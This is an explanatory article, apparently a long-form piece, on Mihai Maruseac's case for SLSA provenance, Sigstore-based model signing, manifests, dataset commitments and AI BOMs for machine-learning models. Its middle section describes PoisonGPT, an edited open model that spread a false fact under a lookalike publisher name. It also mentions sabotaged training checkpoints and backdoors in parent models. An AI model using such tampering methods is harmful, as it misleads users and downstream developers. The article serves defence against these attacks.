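# Mihai Maruseac on SLSA-style provenance and transparency for AI models

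## What SLSA is, and why Maruseac wants it for AI models

Mihai Maruseac is a security engineer who works on the machine learning supply chain, which includes the code, data and earlier models that go into a trained model, and how that model reaches users. Since 2023 he has argued, mostly with co-authors, that training a model is a kind of software build, so a trained model should come with a signed record of what went into it. The template for that record is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an open specification that grades how well software is protected against tampering.

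Maruseac has a PhD in differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a computation reveals about individuals. At Google he created the security team for TensorFlow, the company's open-source framework for training models, and later joined Google's Open Source Security Team, according to the biography in UC OSPO Network's *Mihai Maruseac*. There he worked on GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition), an open-source tool that joins supply-chain records so people can search them together. He also chairs the AI/ML working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In April 2025 that group released a library for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. He has since left Google. Open Source Summit (2026) listed him in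 May as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, and he described his work there as security and privacy in July on the podcast OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He was still leading the working group.

Four texts set out most of the case:

- October 2023: a post on the security blog of Google, which Maruseac wrote with Sarah Meiklejohn and Mark Lodato (the byline is in ReversingLabs' *AI and transparency*).
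- April 2024: a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*. Its nine authors are Shamik Chaudhuri, Kingshuk Dasgupta, Isaac Hepworth, Michael Le, Lodato, Maruseac, Meiklejohn, Tehila Minkus and Kara Olive.
- July 2025: a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. Maruseac's co-authors were Meiklejohn, Hayden Blauzvern, Spencer Schrock, Laurent Simon and Ilia Shumailov.
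- September 2025: CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a collective paper from the supply-chain workstream of the Coalition for Secure AI, in which Maruseac takes part.

The July 2026 podcast is the place to look for what he thinks when nobody else is holding the pen.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

Here, an artifact is any stored data that a process takes in or produces, such as a program, a dataset or a file of model weights. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from an artifact. In practice, any change to the file changes the digest, even one flipped bit among billions of weights. To sign an artifact, its maker applies a secret key to the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key's holder signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

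An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, tied to the identity of whoever makes it. For example, an attestation could be a test score or a claim that one model is a compressed copy of another. Provenance is a record of how an artifact was made, from which inputs and on which system. Anyone can write a false record, so most of the engineering in SLSA concerns who produces the record and whether they could have faked it.

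Signing is difficult in practice because people are bad at looking after keys. Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models, lets publishers sign with keys that they keep themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of the hub's models used this option. Maruseac and his co-authors build instead on Sigstore, a free service that removes the need for a long-lived key. A publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one with Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The publisher signs the digest, enters the signature and certificate in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, and never needs the key again. A thief can still sign a model in someone else's name, but this leaves a log entry that the real publisher can find if they check.

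### SLSA and its build levels

SLSA began as an internal Google control called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the cluster manager that runs Google's production software. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google introduced the control to guard against insiders, so that no single person could change production code without approval. Several people review each change, an approved and hardened system builds the program, and tamper-evident metadata identify all the source code behind it.

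After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, others also saw the need to protect the middle step, the build. Intruders compromised the build platform of SolarWinds, a network software company, and installed an implant that inserted malicious code during each build. The company's updates then carried backdoors to thousands of businesses and the US government. Reading the source code in the repository would not have exposed the malicious code, because it was added afterwards. In 2021 Google published its scheme as SLSA, and soon handed it to OpenSSF.

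The SLSA specification grades builds on four levels:

| Build level | What it adds | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The build platform generates provenance automatically, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates the provenance and signs it | Tampering after the build |
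| 3 | The platform keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps the signing key away from the steps that users define | Tampering during the build |

Level 1 provenance is trivial to forge. Forging level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. At level 3, an attacker has to exploit a vulnerability that is out of most adversaries' reach, and this level is the relevant one for a case like SolarWinds. SLSA rates each artifact independently of its dependencies, so a program at level 3 can contain libraries whose origin nobody has recorded. The specification's maintainers chose this so that projects could make progress without waiting for everything upstream of them.

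The current version is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025. It has a Build Track, with the levels above, and a new Source Track, which grades how a project writes, reviews and manages its code. Two more tracks are in development. According to the working draft of SLSA's *What's new*, a Build Environment Track would help organizations check the components of the build platform, and a Dependency Track would help producers control the risk from third-party components.

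### Training as a build

The 2023 post starts by comparing the lifecycles of software and AI models. Training, like a software build, turns input artifacts into output artifacts. In this comparison, the training code is the source, the datasets are the dependencies, and the finished weights are the package. A model hub corresponds to the registry programmers download libraries from.

Chaudhuri and colleagues extend the scheme to the steps around training. They treat cleaning a dataset as a build whose package is a new dataset. Quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision, is also a build. So is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further for a new task and has that model as one of its dependencies. A released model is then the result of a chain of builds, each with its own provenance.

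Maruseac, Meiklejohn and Lodato argued that if the lifecycles match, the points of attack match too, so the defenses that protect ordinary software should carry over. "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA," they wrote. In the same paragraph, they allowed that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. If a model's character comes mostly from its data, I think this is a larger concession than it looks.

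Chaudhuri and colleagues say datasets are arguably more important than the code that defines a model's architecture. SLSA would deal with such inputs in its Dependency Track, which is still unfinished.

Users need the record because, according to the 2023 post, inspecting a model is not enough to show whether someone has given it bad behavior. The white paper adds that specialists can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and tests reach only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Maruseac told OpenSSF in 2026 that users discover that a model is malicious "only when you execute the model."

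That is too strong as a general rule. Some malicious models carry ordinary malware in their files, often through storage formats that can run code on loading, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found over a hundred such cases on Hugging Face. Antivirus software often misses this malware, but there is code to find. The claim holds much better for behavior encoded in the weights. To judge what such a model might do, a user has to rely on knowing who trained it, with what code, on which data, and whether anyone could have swapped it since.

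The white paper acknowledges problems in applying existing tools to AI models. The contents of a dataset can change without a new version number, and datasets are often too large for people to review. Training tends to be a series of ad hoc steps across several systems, on specialized hardware that is hard to isolate. Because a run is long and expensive, engineers sometimes add new data or code while it is in progress. All this makes the higher build levels particularly hard to reach for models. The 2023 post offered a ready-made SLSA platform only for training that needs no GPUs or TPUs, the chips that do the heavy computation, so it excluded practically every large language model. The analogy between software builds and training is useful for identifying where attacks can happen, but it gives much less assurance that tools made for software builds will work on training runs.

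### PoisonGPT, and what a signature would catch

The 2023 post uses PoisonGPT as its example of tampering. Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it with ROME, a technique for changing single facts in a trained model. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise answered much as before. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the two versions differed by 0.1% in accuracy. (A toxicity benchmark is an odd place to look for a false fact about the moon, so this is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds. Still, no benchmark asks about everything, and the attacker picks the fact.)

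They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI, as the AI Incident Database records, but it did not warn them that the model would spread falsehoods. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest in the problem, because they worked at Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

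If EleutherAI had signed the original model, edited weights published with that signature would fail the check, because the digest would no longer match. An attacker could instead sign the edited weights and pass the check, but under a different identity, which investigators could trace. PoisonGPT was closer to this second case, because it used a lookalike repository. In such a case, a signature protects only users who know which signer to expect, and someone who overlooks a missing "h" in a repository's name may well overlook it in the signer's name too.

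Neither check helps with damage that precedes the signature. If an attacker corrupts a model during training, the honest publisher signs the corrupted weights and every verification succeeds. Maruseac, Meiklejohn and Lodato list three openings of this kind that signing leaves and SLSA could address:

- Someone compromises the source repository. Provenance identifies the code that the training job used, and a user can compare it with the official version.
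- Someone compromises the training process. A hardened platform makes this harder, and keeps the attacker from forging the record.
- A vulnerability enters through a component such as the training framework. If the provenance names the framework's version, its users can find every model that they need to retrain.

The third helps only with cleaning up, not with prevention. It may still be the most useful, given how often frameworks turn out to have flaws. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite several attacks on PyTorch, a widely used framework, some through its dependencies and some through its automated build pipeline.

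For the second opening, they cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. Maruseac described this kind of sabotage to OpenSSF: interns corrupted a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the model, and another intern's job then restarted from it. Signing might have caught this if the training job had signed each checkpoint and verified it before loading, which Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend for long jobs on shared systems. So whether signing can catch tampering, or provenance is needed, depends partly on how early the signing starts.

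### The objection that it is too early

Meiklejohn and colleagues think the most reasonable opposing view is that supply-chain attacks are not the most urgent problem facing open models. According to this view, the tools and the ecosystem are also still too unstable for anyone to deploy solutions now, and any solution that worked would cost too much to be practical.

The authors respond to concerns about overhead by measuring that of their signing library, which they consider acceptable. They address timing by proposing that model hubs go first, signing models at upload and verifying them there, so that nobody has to build protections into frameworks or other low-level tools that may soon change. They support the case for urgency by pointing to attacks that have already happened, which show that the risk is real but not that it is more pressing than the other problems of open models.

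The reply on timing has held up for signatures. Maruseac told OpenSSF in 2026 that NVIDIA was already signing the new models on its hub. He said Kaggle, another model hub, had been working with his group to sign models at upload and verify them on Kaggle's servers.

But this defends only signing, and SLSA requires more. Provenance has to come from the system that runs the training. The reply proposes leaving that kind of low-level tooling for later, and the paper's measurements do not include what it takes to harden such a system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced the signing library in 2025, described trusted provenance for machine learning as "a future step". Asked in 2026 about a supply chain in which every training artifact has a signature and provenance, Maruseac said it could come "maybe in a few years or maybe earlier", depending on how many people contribute.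 The abstract of a talk on provenance in a working training pipeline, for a community event held that October (OpenSSF, 2026), still began from the premise that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks such as SLSA".

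## How a provenance record ties code, data and weights together

Suppose a small lab downloads an open model, A, and fine-tunes it on a dataset, D, with a training framework, F. It publishes the result as model B. A provenance record for B has two layers. The outer layer is a statement in the in-toto format, an open standard for attestations. Its subject field lists the artifacts that the attestation applies to, according to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, and gives a digest for each. The inner layer follows the format that SLSA defines for builds. For model B, the main fields might look like this:

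| Field | Content for model B | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| subject | B's name and digest | Ties the record to these exact weights |
| buildType | Web address of a page describing the fine-tuning procedure | Explains how to read the other fields |
| externalParameters | Training repository and branch; the names of A and D | Shows what the engineer requested |
| resolvedDependencies | Exact commit of the training code; digests of A, D and the F package | Shows what the job actually fetched |
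| builder.id | Web address identifying the training platform | Shows whom users have to trust |

The engineer requests the main branch of the training code, but that branch may change later, so the platform also records the commit it fetched. D needs a digest for the same reason. SLSA advises against also listing the learning rate and similar settings as external parameters, because users have to check those parameters and a long list is hard to check. The lab can instead keep the settings in a file next to the training code, where the commit covers them.

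The training platform signs the record. If the engineer signed it, B's users would have to trust the engineer about what it contains. SLSA tells users to accept only specific pairs of signer and platform. For example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions, its build service, but not for Google Cloud Build. The platform's identity also covers the hardware and the people who run the service. GitHub Actions can run jobs on a customer's own machines, and SLSA suggests that each of these machines might need a separate identity, since not every user will trust them. Similarly, if a lab trains on its own cluster, outsiders have to trust the lab as the builder.

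To check B, a user computes its digest and compares it with the subject, then verifies the signature and the pairing of signer and platform. The user then compares the build type and external parameters with what they expected, and should reject any parameters they don't recognize. They can use A's digest to find A's own provenance, if it has any.

This scheme has a gap that matters more for models than for most software. SLSA build level 3 requires the external parameters to be complete, but requires only "best effort" on resolvedDependencies. If the engineer passes D's name to the platform as a parameter, a level 3 record must include it. But if the training script contains D's address and downloads the data itself, D belongs only among the dependencies, and a valid level 3 record could omit it. A reader could still find D by reading the script at the recorded commit if the lab publishes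 its code.

### One digest for a model with many files

The subject field needs a digest for B, but open models usually come as a folder of weight files, configuration files and a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes). The usual solution is a manifest, which lists each file with its digest. If B has three files with digests h1, h2 and h3, joining these end to end and hashing the result gives a single root digest, H(h1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3). Changing any file changes the root digest.

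Meiklejohn and colleagues hash a folder's contents in alphabetical order of their full paths, so that the publisher and the user get the same hash. Their library can also split a large file into chunks (1 GB by default) and hash the list of chunk digests.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that puts one signature over the whole manifest. The signer can use Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a bare key. CoSAI argues that signing each file separately would complicate verification and could let the files become inconsistent with one another. The manifest still lists a digest for each file, so a computer can hash many files at once and users can check only the files they need, for example when a hub offers the same weights in several formats.

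Meiklejohn and colleagues measured what this costs on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, averaging five runs for each model:

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-2b | 14.03 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| gemma-7b | 47.74 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 261.93 | 157.26 | 157.97 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,275.95 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 |

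Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model tested, took a little over 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. Signing added between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds for every model tested, mostly for the call to Sigstore's public log. Verifying a signature takes about 6 milliseconds because it happens offline, but the user first has to hash the whole model again.

The hashing times for small models are probably misleadingly short. Mixtral-8x22B is about five and a half times the size of gemma-7b but took 90 times as long to hash. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, and the smaller models fit there, so the machine could avoid much of the slow reading from disk. Hashing a 48 GB model straight from disk should take longer than two seconds.

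Even so, hashing takes little time compared with the other work a large model involves. Hashing a 1 TB file took 800 seconds, while saving it took 4,151 seconds. Provenance for B would need more hashing than a signature does, because the platform also has to compute digests for A and D. If A were Llama-3.1-405B, hashing would take about half an hour each for A and B on the same machine, plus the time for D. A lab with the resources to fine-tune a model of that size can probably handle the extra hashing.

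It is harder to get everyone to compute the root digest in the same way. Two people with identical weights will get different root digests if only one of them includes the bookkeeping files of the version control system git, or if they use different hash functions. In November 2025, García Veytia (2025) proposed adding a command to the signing library that prints a model's root digest, following the same rules as the signing command. Maruseac reviewed the proposal and asked whether the command should also print every file's digest. Another participant wanted only the root digest, to use as the subject of other attestations. Maruseac then suggested printing the root digest by default and the full list on request.

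The documentation for securesign's *Model Transparency*, a separately maintained copy of the library, includes such a command. It describes the subject of an OMS signature as a list of file paths and digests, whereas García Veytia's proposal describes the subject as the root digest. Software that matches records by subject would have to handle both.

In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the GitHub user ralphbean describes how different parties could make separate attestations about the same root digest as a model moves from its producer to a company that uses it. The producer signs the model and adds provenance and a list of components. The hub signs the files it received. The company's security team checks all this and adds a signed summary, and its quality team adds test results. Before the model runs, a server checks that the signatures and attestations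 from both teams are present.

In the companion proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues against putting the other attestations under the model's signature. If a publisher collected them in one growing file and signed that file along with the model, any later addition, such as a security scan, would invalidate the signature. But if they are kept separate, someone could delete B's provenance without breaking B's signature. ralphbean answers that users who care about provenance should refuse models that lack it.

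### The prototype

In a post for Google, Maruseac, Meiklejohn and Lodato (2023) announced experimental provenance support for "smaller ML models". The example in *SLSA for Models* trains a very small model on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, then saves the model and generates provenance for it. It runs on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Platform, and the user can choose from six file formats, three for TensorFlow and three for PyTorch. The prototype does not use accelerators (GPUs or TPUs). Its developers left these for future work, along with training runs that take several hours.

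This shows that an existing build platform can produce provenance for a trained model, but it gives little information about the models most people download.

All six formats store the model in a single file, whereas TensorFlow's SavedModel format uses a folder. The prototype could generate provenance for every file in the folder, but verification had problems, and the hashes in the provenance differed from the hash that the signing tool produced. A user therefore could not simply match the provenance to the signature by digest. The developers postponed support for folders until SLSA had a standard way to handle them for all software, not only models.

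In its September 2025 paper, CoSAI suggests that the signing tool could compute a root digest from the manifest, which other documents, such as SLSA attestations, could use to refer to the model. This step is optional and works only if the tools that generate provenance follow the same procedure. CoSAI also expects the signing library to support signed provenance in future releases. Sigstore's *Releases* lists new signing methods and hash functions up to version 1.1.1, but no provenance feature.

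### Obstacles to the higher build levels

The 2023 post said that SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning, and that trainers should harden the training process and have it output provenance "just like a conventional build process". But an abstract from the same month, for a talk at the software packaging conference PackagingCon, described SLSA for machine learning as different because it has to account for datasets, preprocessing and pretrained models. The example of model B mostly supports the post on the format, since every input has a field. The hard part is building a platform that fills in those fields correctly even when the person training the model would rather it didn't.

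Level 2 looks feasible for many training jobs on hosted platforms, but level 3 is much harder. The obstacles that Chaudhuri and colleagues list for training conflict with specific parts of SLSA:

- **Ad hoc steps.** A build type should come with unambiguous instructions for starting the build. An engineer who cleans data on one system, trains on another and makes adjustments by hand along the way has no such instructions to give. The lab could divide the work into several builds with their own provenance, but it would still have to turn the manual steps into scripts.
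- **Data added mid-run.** At level 3, outsiders to the platform must have no way to influence a build except through the external parameters, so engineers could no longer slip new data or code into a running job. The lab could stop the job at a checkpoint and treat the rest as a new build, with the checkpoint as its parent model. But that means the very restart that the engineers wanted to avoid.
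- **Isolation.** Build platforms usually run each job in a sandbox, which restricts what the job can reach. The white paper expects full sandboxing of training to be "difficult and costly".
- **An independent recorder.** For a high level of assurance, the software that generates provenance has to run where the person who starts the job cannot control it. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI needs custom, reusable trainers, which must also support accelerators.

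Level 3 requires the platform to keep signing credentials out of the training script's reach. This matters even when the certificate names the training workload instead of a developer, as it can in the process that Sigstore recommends. For a job on GitHub Actions, securesign's documentation shows that the workload's identity is the address of the workflow file and its branch. That is better evidence than a person's email address, but if the script can reach the credentials, whoever wrote the script can sign a false record under the workload's name.

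In ordinary software, other people can also catch a false record by rebuilding the artifact and, if the build is deterministic, comparing the digests. SLSA provenance was designed partly to let them do the rebuild. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that reproducible and deterministic builds are much harder to achieve in training. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model, and a different digest might not mean that anyone had lied. Users of models therefore depend more on the recorder than users of most software do.

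How much this applies depends on the kind of training. Fine-tuning B on a fixed dataset with one script might take a few hours, and a platform could plausibly offer that as a standard service. The worst case is a long pretraining run in which many engineers intervene. At the time of the white paper, Google was adopting the SLSA format for its own models and binding each model to the service account (an account for an application rather than a person) that trained it. This lets Google detect an insider who later overwrites the weights, even if the record of what went into training is incomplete.

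### Three ways to record a training run

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three methods for recording what a job reads and writes. All three require every model and dataset to have a unique identifier and versions that nobody can alter. Otherwise, a record might list a dataset that has since changed. They warn that provenance is difficult to add to training workflows later.

| Method | How it works | Coverage | Main weakness |
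| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit logging | Libraries that load data and save checkpoints record each use | Everything that passes through those libraries | Jobs can read and write data in other ways |
| Log harvesting | Software searches low-level infrastructure logs of file access | All file access on the infrastructure | It is often hard to tell which model or dataset a log entry refers to |
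| Execution sandbox | The job declares its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox records each of them and blocks access to anything else | All inputs and outputs of jobs in the sandbox | The organization has to make every team use it |

Suppose the engineer adds another dataset, E, halfway through the training of B. Explicit logging records this if the engineer uses the standard loading library, but not if a custom script reads the files directly. Log harvesting would show that the job opened some files, but someone would have to work out that they belonged to E. The logs also can't show whether the job trained on the files or only opened them. A sandbox would block access to E unless the engineer had declared it beforehand.

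The methods also differ in how easily the engineer could falsify the record. Logging libraries usually run inside the training job, where the engineer may be able to change or bypass them. Infrastructure logs and sandboxes can run outside it. The sandbox best matches level 3, but it also requires the most from engineers, who would have to give up some of the improvisation the white paper describes.

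In 2024, Google gave each version of a dataset or model an identifier that its loading libraries could use, which tied later jobs to the exact version. It was also exploring how to extract provenance from its existing logs of data access, so that it would not have to rely only on its AI platforms for a full list of inputs. Using logs is probably the most practical choice for a company that already keeps them, but it offers little to a small lab that rents its computers.

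### Attested training

Later work has tried to prove what happened in a training run as well as record it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of claim that a run should produce, covering the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and run details such as start and end times. Sigstore would sign the claims, which would be tied to the model's digest.

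Tan and colleagues then propose a "promotion gate", a security check that a model must pass before an organization trains with it or deploys it. The gate checks signatures and provenance, scans the files for malicious code, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing.

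This position paper reports no working system or measurements. The authors plan to test how many attack steps the gate catches, how much delay it adds and whether its reports help people make decisions. They consider SLSA and Sigstore weak on AI-specific problems, including the origin of data, a less favorable view than the 2023 post's. But their own design does not specify who or what records the training claims. A gate can confirm that the lab signed its claims about B even if the lab left E out of them.

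Melara (2025) of Intel Labs gave a talk, *Building trust in ML*, on mapping the model lifecycle to protect its integrity. CoSAI mentions Intel's Project Atlas in connection with C2PA, a format that could hold a model's manifest, though it considers C2PA more elaborate than a signature requires. CoSAI leaves combining signing with confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a computation, to future research. Such hardware could in principle be the independent recorder that level 3 requires.

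Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the platform. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in which the trainer gives a verifier a transcript of the run, meant to show that a particular algorithm, dataset and settings produced the model. However, the verifier needs the entire training dataset, which many labs would refuse to hand over. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the training was correct without revealing the data. Researchers have built them for logistic regression and neural networks, but the proofs are either very large or very slow to produce. As of July 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no such system that could scale to large models at a reasonable cost.

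## Where to record datasets and parent models

A lab can identify a training dataset by a name or web address, which shows where the lab got it, or by a digest, which fixes its contents. Neither helps a photographer who wants to know whether the lab trained on a particular picture. The lab needs a commitment to answer that question, which is a short value that binds it to every example in the data. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues were still weighing these options and others in between. They noted that a record of each example could be used to answer questions about individual items, but would be larger and take more effort to generate.

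A dataset's digest, like a model's, works only if everyone computes it the same way, but the same rows could be in one file or fifty, and in any order. Chaudhuri and colleagues considered standardizing the data before hashing with Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets. This would be a new use for the format, which its developers designed to help people find and understand datasets. Signatures and provenance work much better for data that a lab imports at intervals in fixed versions than for search logs, which grow continuously. The white paper says only that data like these logs might need a more specialized approach.

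### A commitment to every example

Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a scheme that lets a trainer answer questions about single items without revealing the rest of the data. It comes from key transparency, a technique that WhatsApp uses to make its users' encryption keys checkable. An item can be one example or a whole dataset. The trainer builds the commitment in four steps:

1. Generate a key pair for a verifiable random function (VRF). Only the holder of the secret key, sk, can compute the function, but the holder can prove to others that a result is correct.
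2. Give each item Dᵢ a position that looks random, dᵢ = H(VRF(sk, Dᵢ)), where H is a hash function.
3. Pick a random number rᵢ for each item and compute a leaf value, hᵢ = H(Dᵢ, rᵢ).
4. Place the leaves at their positions in a Merkle tree, in which each node above the leaves holds a hash computed from the nodes below it. The hash at the top, the Merkle root, is the commitment. The trainer publishes it with the public key.

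The secret key and the random numbers prevent guessing. A proof about one item reveals some hashes and partial positions of its neighbors. If these were plain hashes of the data, anyone could hash an item they suspected was there and look for a match.

When someone asks about an item, the trainer computes its position and proves the position is correct. If the item is in the set, the trainer also supplies the neighboring hashes along the path from the leaf to the root. The verifier combines them and checks that the result equals the published root.

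If the item is not in the set, the trainer proves that its position is empty. Suppose that positions have three bits and the tree has leaves at 001, 010, 110 and 111. An item with position 011 would belong under the node for positions that start with 0. The trainer proves that this node is in the tree and that its only children are 001 and 010, so there is nothing at 011. The trainer can't choose a different, empty position for an awkward item, because the VRF allows only one provable result for each input. (The paper's printed verification algorithm swaps the checks for presence and absence, but its prose describes them correctly.)

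The authors timed the scheme using code from Parakeet, a registry developed for WhatsApp. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, while proving or verifying a single answer took tens of microseconds. They couldn't test more entries with the data in memory, but they expect disk storage to allow billions. Fine-tuning datasets fit easily within the tested range. For example, someone teaching an image model a visual style might use only a few hundred pictures, and could prove that none came from a given list of copyrighted works. The pretraining data of a large language model can run to billions of documents, a scale that remains untested.

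The proofs apply only to exact copies. If a newspaper asks about an article, the trainer can give a valid proof of absence even after training on a version with different line breaks, because any change to the text produces a different position. If the trainer committed to whole datasets as single items, the answer for any individual article would be negative. A standard layout would help with line breaks, but not with excerpts or cropped pictures.

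Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. Nothing shows that the trainer used the committed data to train the model. A trainer could commit to a clean dataset, train on another one, and then give flawless proofs about the clean one. The authors suggest several ways to close this gap:

- The trainer could show the data to a trusted party, such as a regulator, and prove to it that they produced the model.
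- The trainer could publish a zero-knowledge proof of training, if such proofs become practical for large models.
- The training could run in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a computation and can attest to which code ran. The same environment would compute the commitment.

They leave all of this to future work and warn that transparency measures could become "a check-box exercise that provides a false sense of transparency".

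The commitment has some value despite the gap, because a trainer who publishes it with the model cannot quietly revise the list of data after a lawsuit or give different answers to different people. But the people most likely to ask are copyright holders who suspect the trainer used their work, and a dishonest trainer can prepare for them by leaving that work out of the commitment.

### SLSA provenance or an AI BOM

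Meiklejohn and colleagues imagine storing the commitment in an AI BOM (AI bill of materials), a structured list of a model's components, including datasets and parent models (existing models from which others are made). Maruseac co-wrote this paper and, a year earlier, the white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues, which leaned toward SLSA provenance instead. In footnote 13, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that they felt SLSA provenance could capture the same supply-chain information as an ML-BOM, another name for an AI BOM. They felt the rest was typically in the model card, a document in which a publisher describes a model's purpose, training and test results. They added that their view might change, and in the main text they list the choice between ML-BOMs and provenance as an open question for the industry.

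One of the main formats for AI BOMs is CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. It has supported ML-BOMs since version 1.5, and the standards body Ecma International has ratified CycloneDX as ECMA-424. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, uses version 1.7 in its examples. According to the guide, an ML-BOM typically covers:

- the model's name, version, developer, license and architecture
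- the datasets, including their sources, how the developers selected and acquired them, and how they processed them
- the hardware, software and settings used for training and testing
- the intended uses, known limitations and ethical considerations
- the environmental costs, such as energy and water for cooling

The other main format is SPDX. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the Linux Foundation's October 2024 guide to writing AI BOMs in SPDX 3.0.

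The footnote is right about much of this list. Software, datasets and parent models fit in SLSA provenance, and intended uses and limitations fit in a model card, for which CycloneDX has a field. The weak point is the description of the data. SLSA has no standard fields for how a lab selected or acquired a dataset, and Meiklejohn and colleagues find that model cards are often vague about training data. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) also argues that model cards fall short in machine readability and in tracing a model's ancestry. Provenance and a model card could therefore cover the contents of an AI BOM only if publishers wrote much better model cards than they usually do.

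A request to the SLSA project would list parent models in resolvedDependencies, as in the example record for model B. A later proposal for OpenSSF's model signing library rejects this and would name the parent in the AI BOM instead. CycloneDX has a field for a component's ancestors, and SPDX has a matching relationship type. The proposal's main argument is that SLSA isn't transitive, so the build level of a fine-tuned model gives no information about how its parent was made. A model may come from a long chain of fine-tuning, merging and quantization, which the AI BOM would represent. ralphbean divides the documents similarly, with provenance describing how the model was built and a bill of materials listing its datasets and foundation models.

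SLSA is not transitive, but that is a poor reason to leave out the parent model. When a platform records the parent's digest, it states which exact weights the job fetched and makes no claim about the parent's own build level. A reader can then use the digest to look for the parent's provenance. An AI BOM that names the parent does not prove how the parent was trained either. The parent also fits SLSA's definition of resolvedDependencies, "artifacts needed at build time", because fine-tuning requires it.

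A better objection is that this field can be incomplete even at level 3. But an AI BOM can be incomplete too, so recording the parent model there instead would help only if someone required complete AI BOMs and had a way to check them.

Ordinary software has the same overlap. In *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM?*, ralphbean asked the SLSA project whether provenance should include everything in a software bill of materials (SBOM) or only the parts of the build system. ralphbean tends to think the `resolvedDependencies` field covers the build process, such as the exact GitHub Actions that ran, while the SBOM covers what the finished program depends on. ralphbean also asked whether SLSA leaves this choice to implementers on purpose.

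This distinction is harder to apply to models. A lab doesn't ship its training data with the weights, yet the data shape the model more than most libraries shape a program. Fine-tuning can leave most of the parent's weights unchanged, so the parent is fairly literally a component. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate a larger one and may contain none of its weights. A strict division could therefore list the parent in the AI BOM for a fine-tuned model but in the provenance for a distilled one. Someone who discovers a backdoor in the parent would want to find both models.

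### The draft dependency track

Part of the answer may come from SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a working draft that its maintainers may still change or discard. It covers organizations that bring in third-party software for their builds. Such an organization would run a platform that admits each dependency and issues a separate record of how it came in. The draft has three levels above zero:

| Dependency level | What the organization and its platform do |
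| --- | --- |
| 1: Inventoried | Record every dependency by name, version and digest; the records may be unsigned |
| 2: Controlled | Bring in dependencies through the platform, check their integrity and any publisher's signature, and sign the records |
| 3: Screened | Block all other routes, keep the signing key away from the dependencies' code, and record whether each dependency has attestations of its own and whether they passed verification |

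A lab that fine-tunes someone else's model could use such a record to show that it checked the parent's signature. At level 3, the record would also show whether the parent came with provenance and whether the platform verified that provenance. Under the draft, producers should refer to these records by digest in resolvedDependencies. A reader could then go from a model's provenance to its parent's record without an AI BOM. An AI BOM could refer to the same records, so the lab wouldn't have to choose between the two documents.

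The proposal for the signing library assumed that the draft put off verifying the provenance of dependencies. The current draft includes this verification when provenance exists, but postpones a stronger tier in which the organization would typically rebuild each dependency itself. Rebuilding a parent model would mean retraining it, which few labs could afford.

The track would still leave gaps for AI. If the parent has no provenance, the platform records it as "unavailable", and users may still accept the parent at level 3, even though the signed record doesn't show how the parent was made. The track covers only third-party dependencies, so it excludes a lab's own data. SLSA's draft format for the records also requires a registry, a name and a version for each dependency. A model from Hugging Face has equivalents of all three, but a lab's collection of crawled web pages may have none.

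### Who vouches for each record

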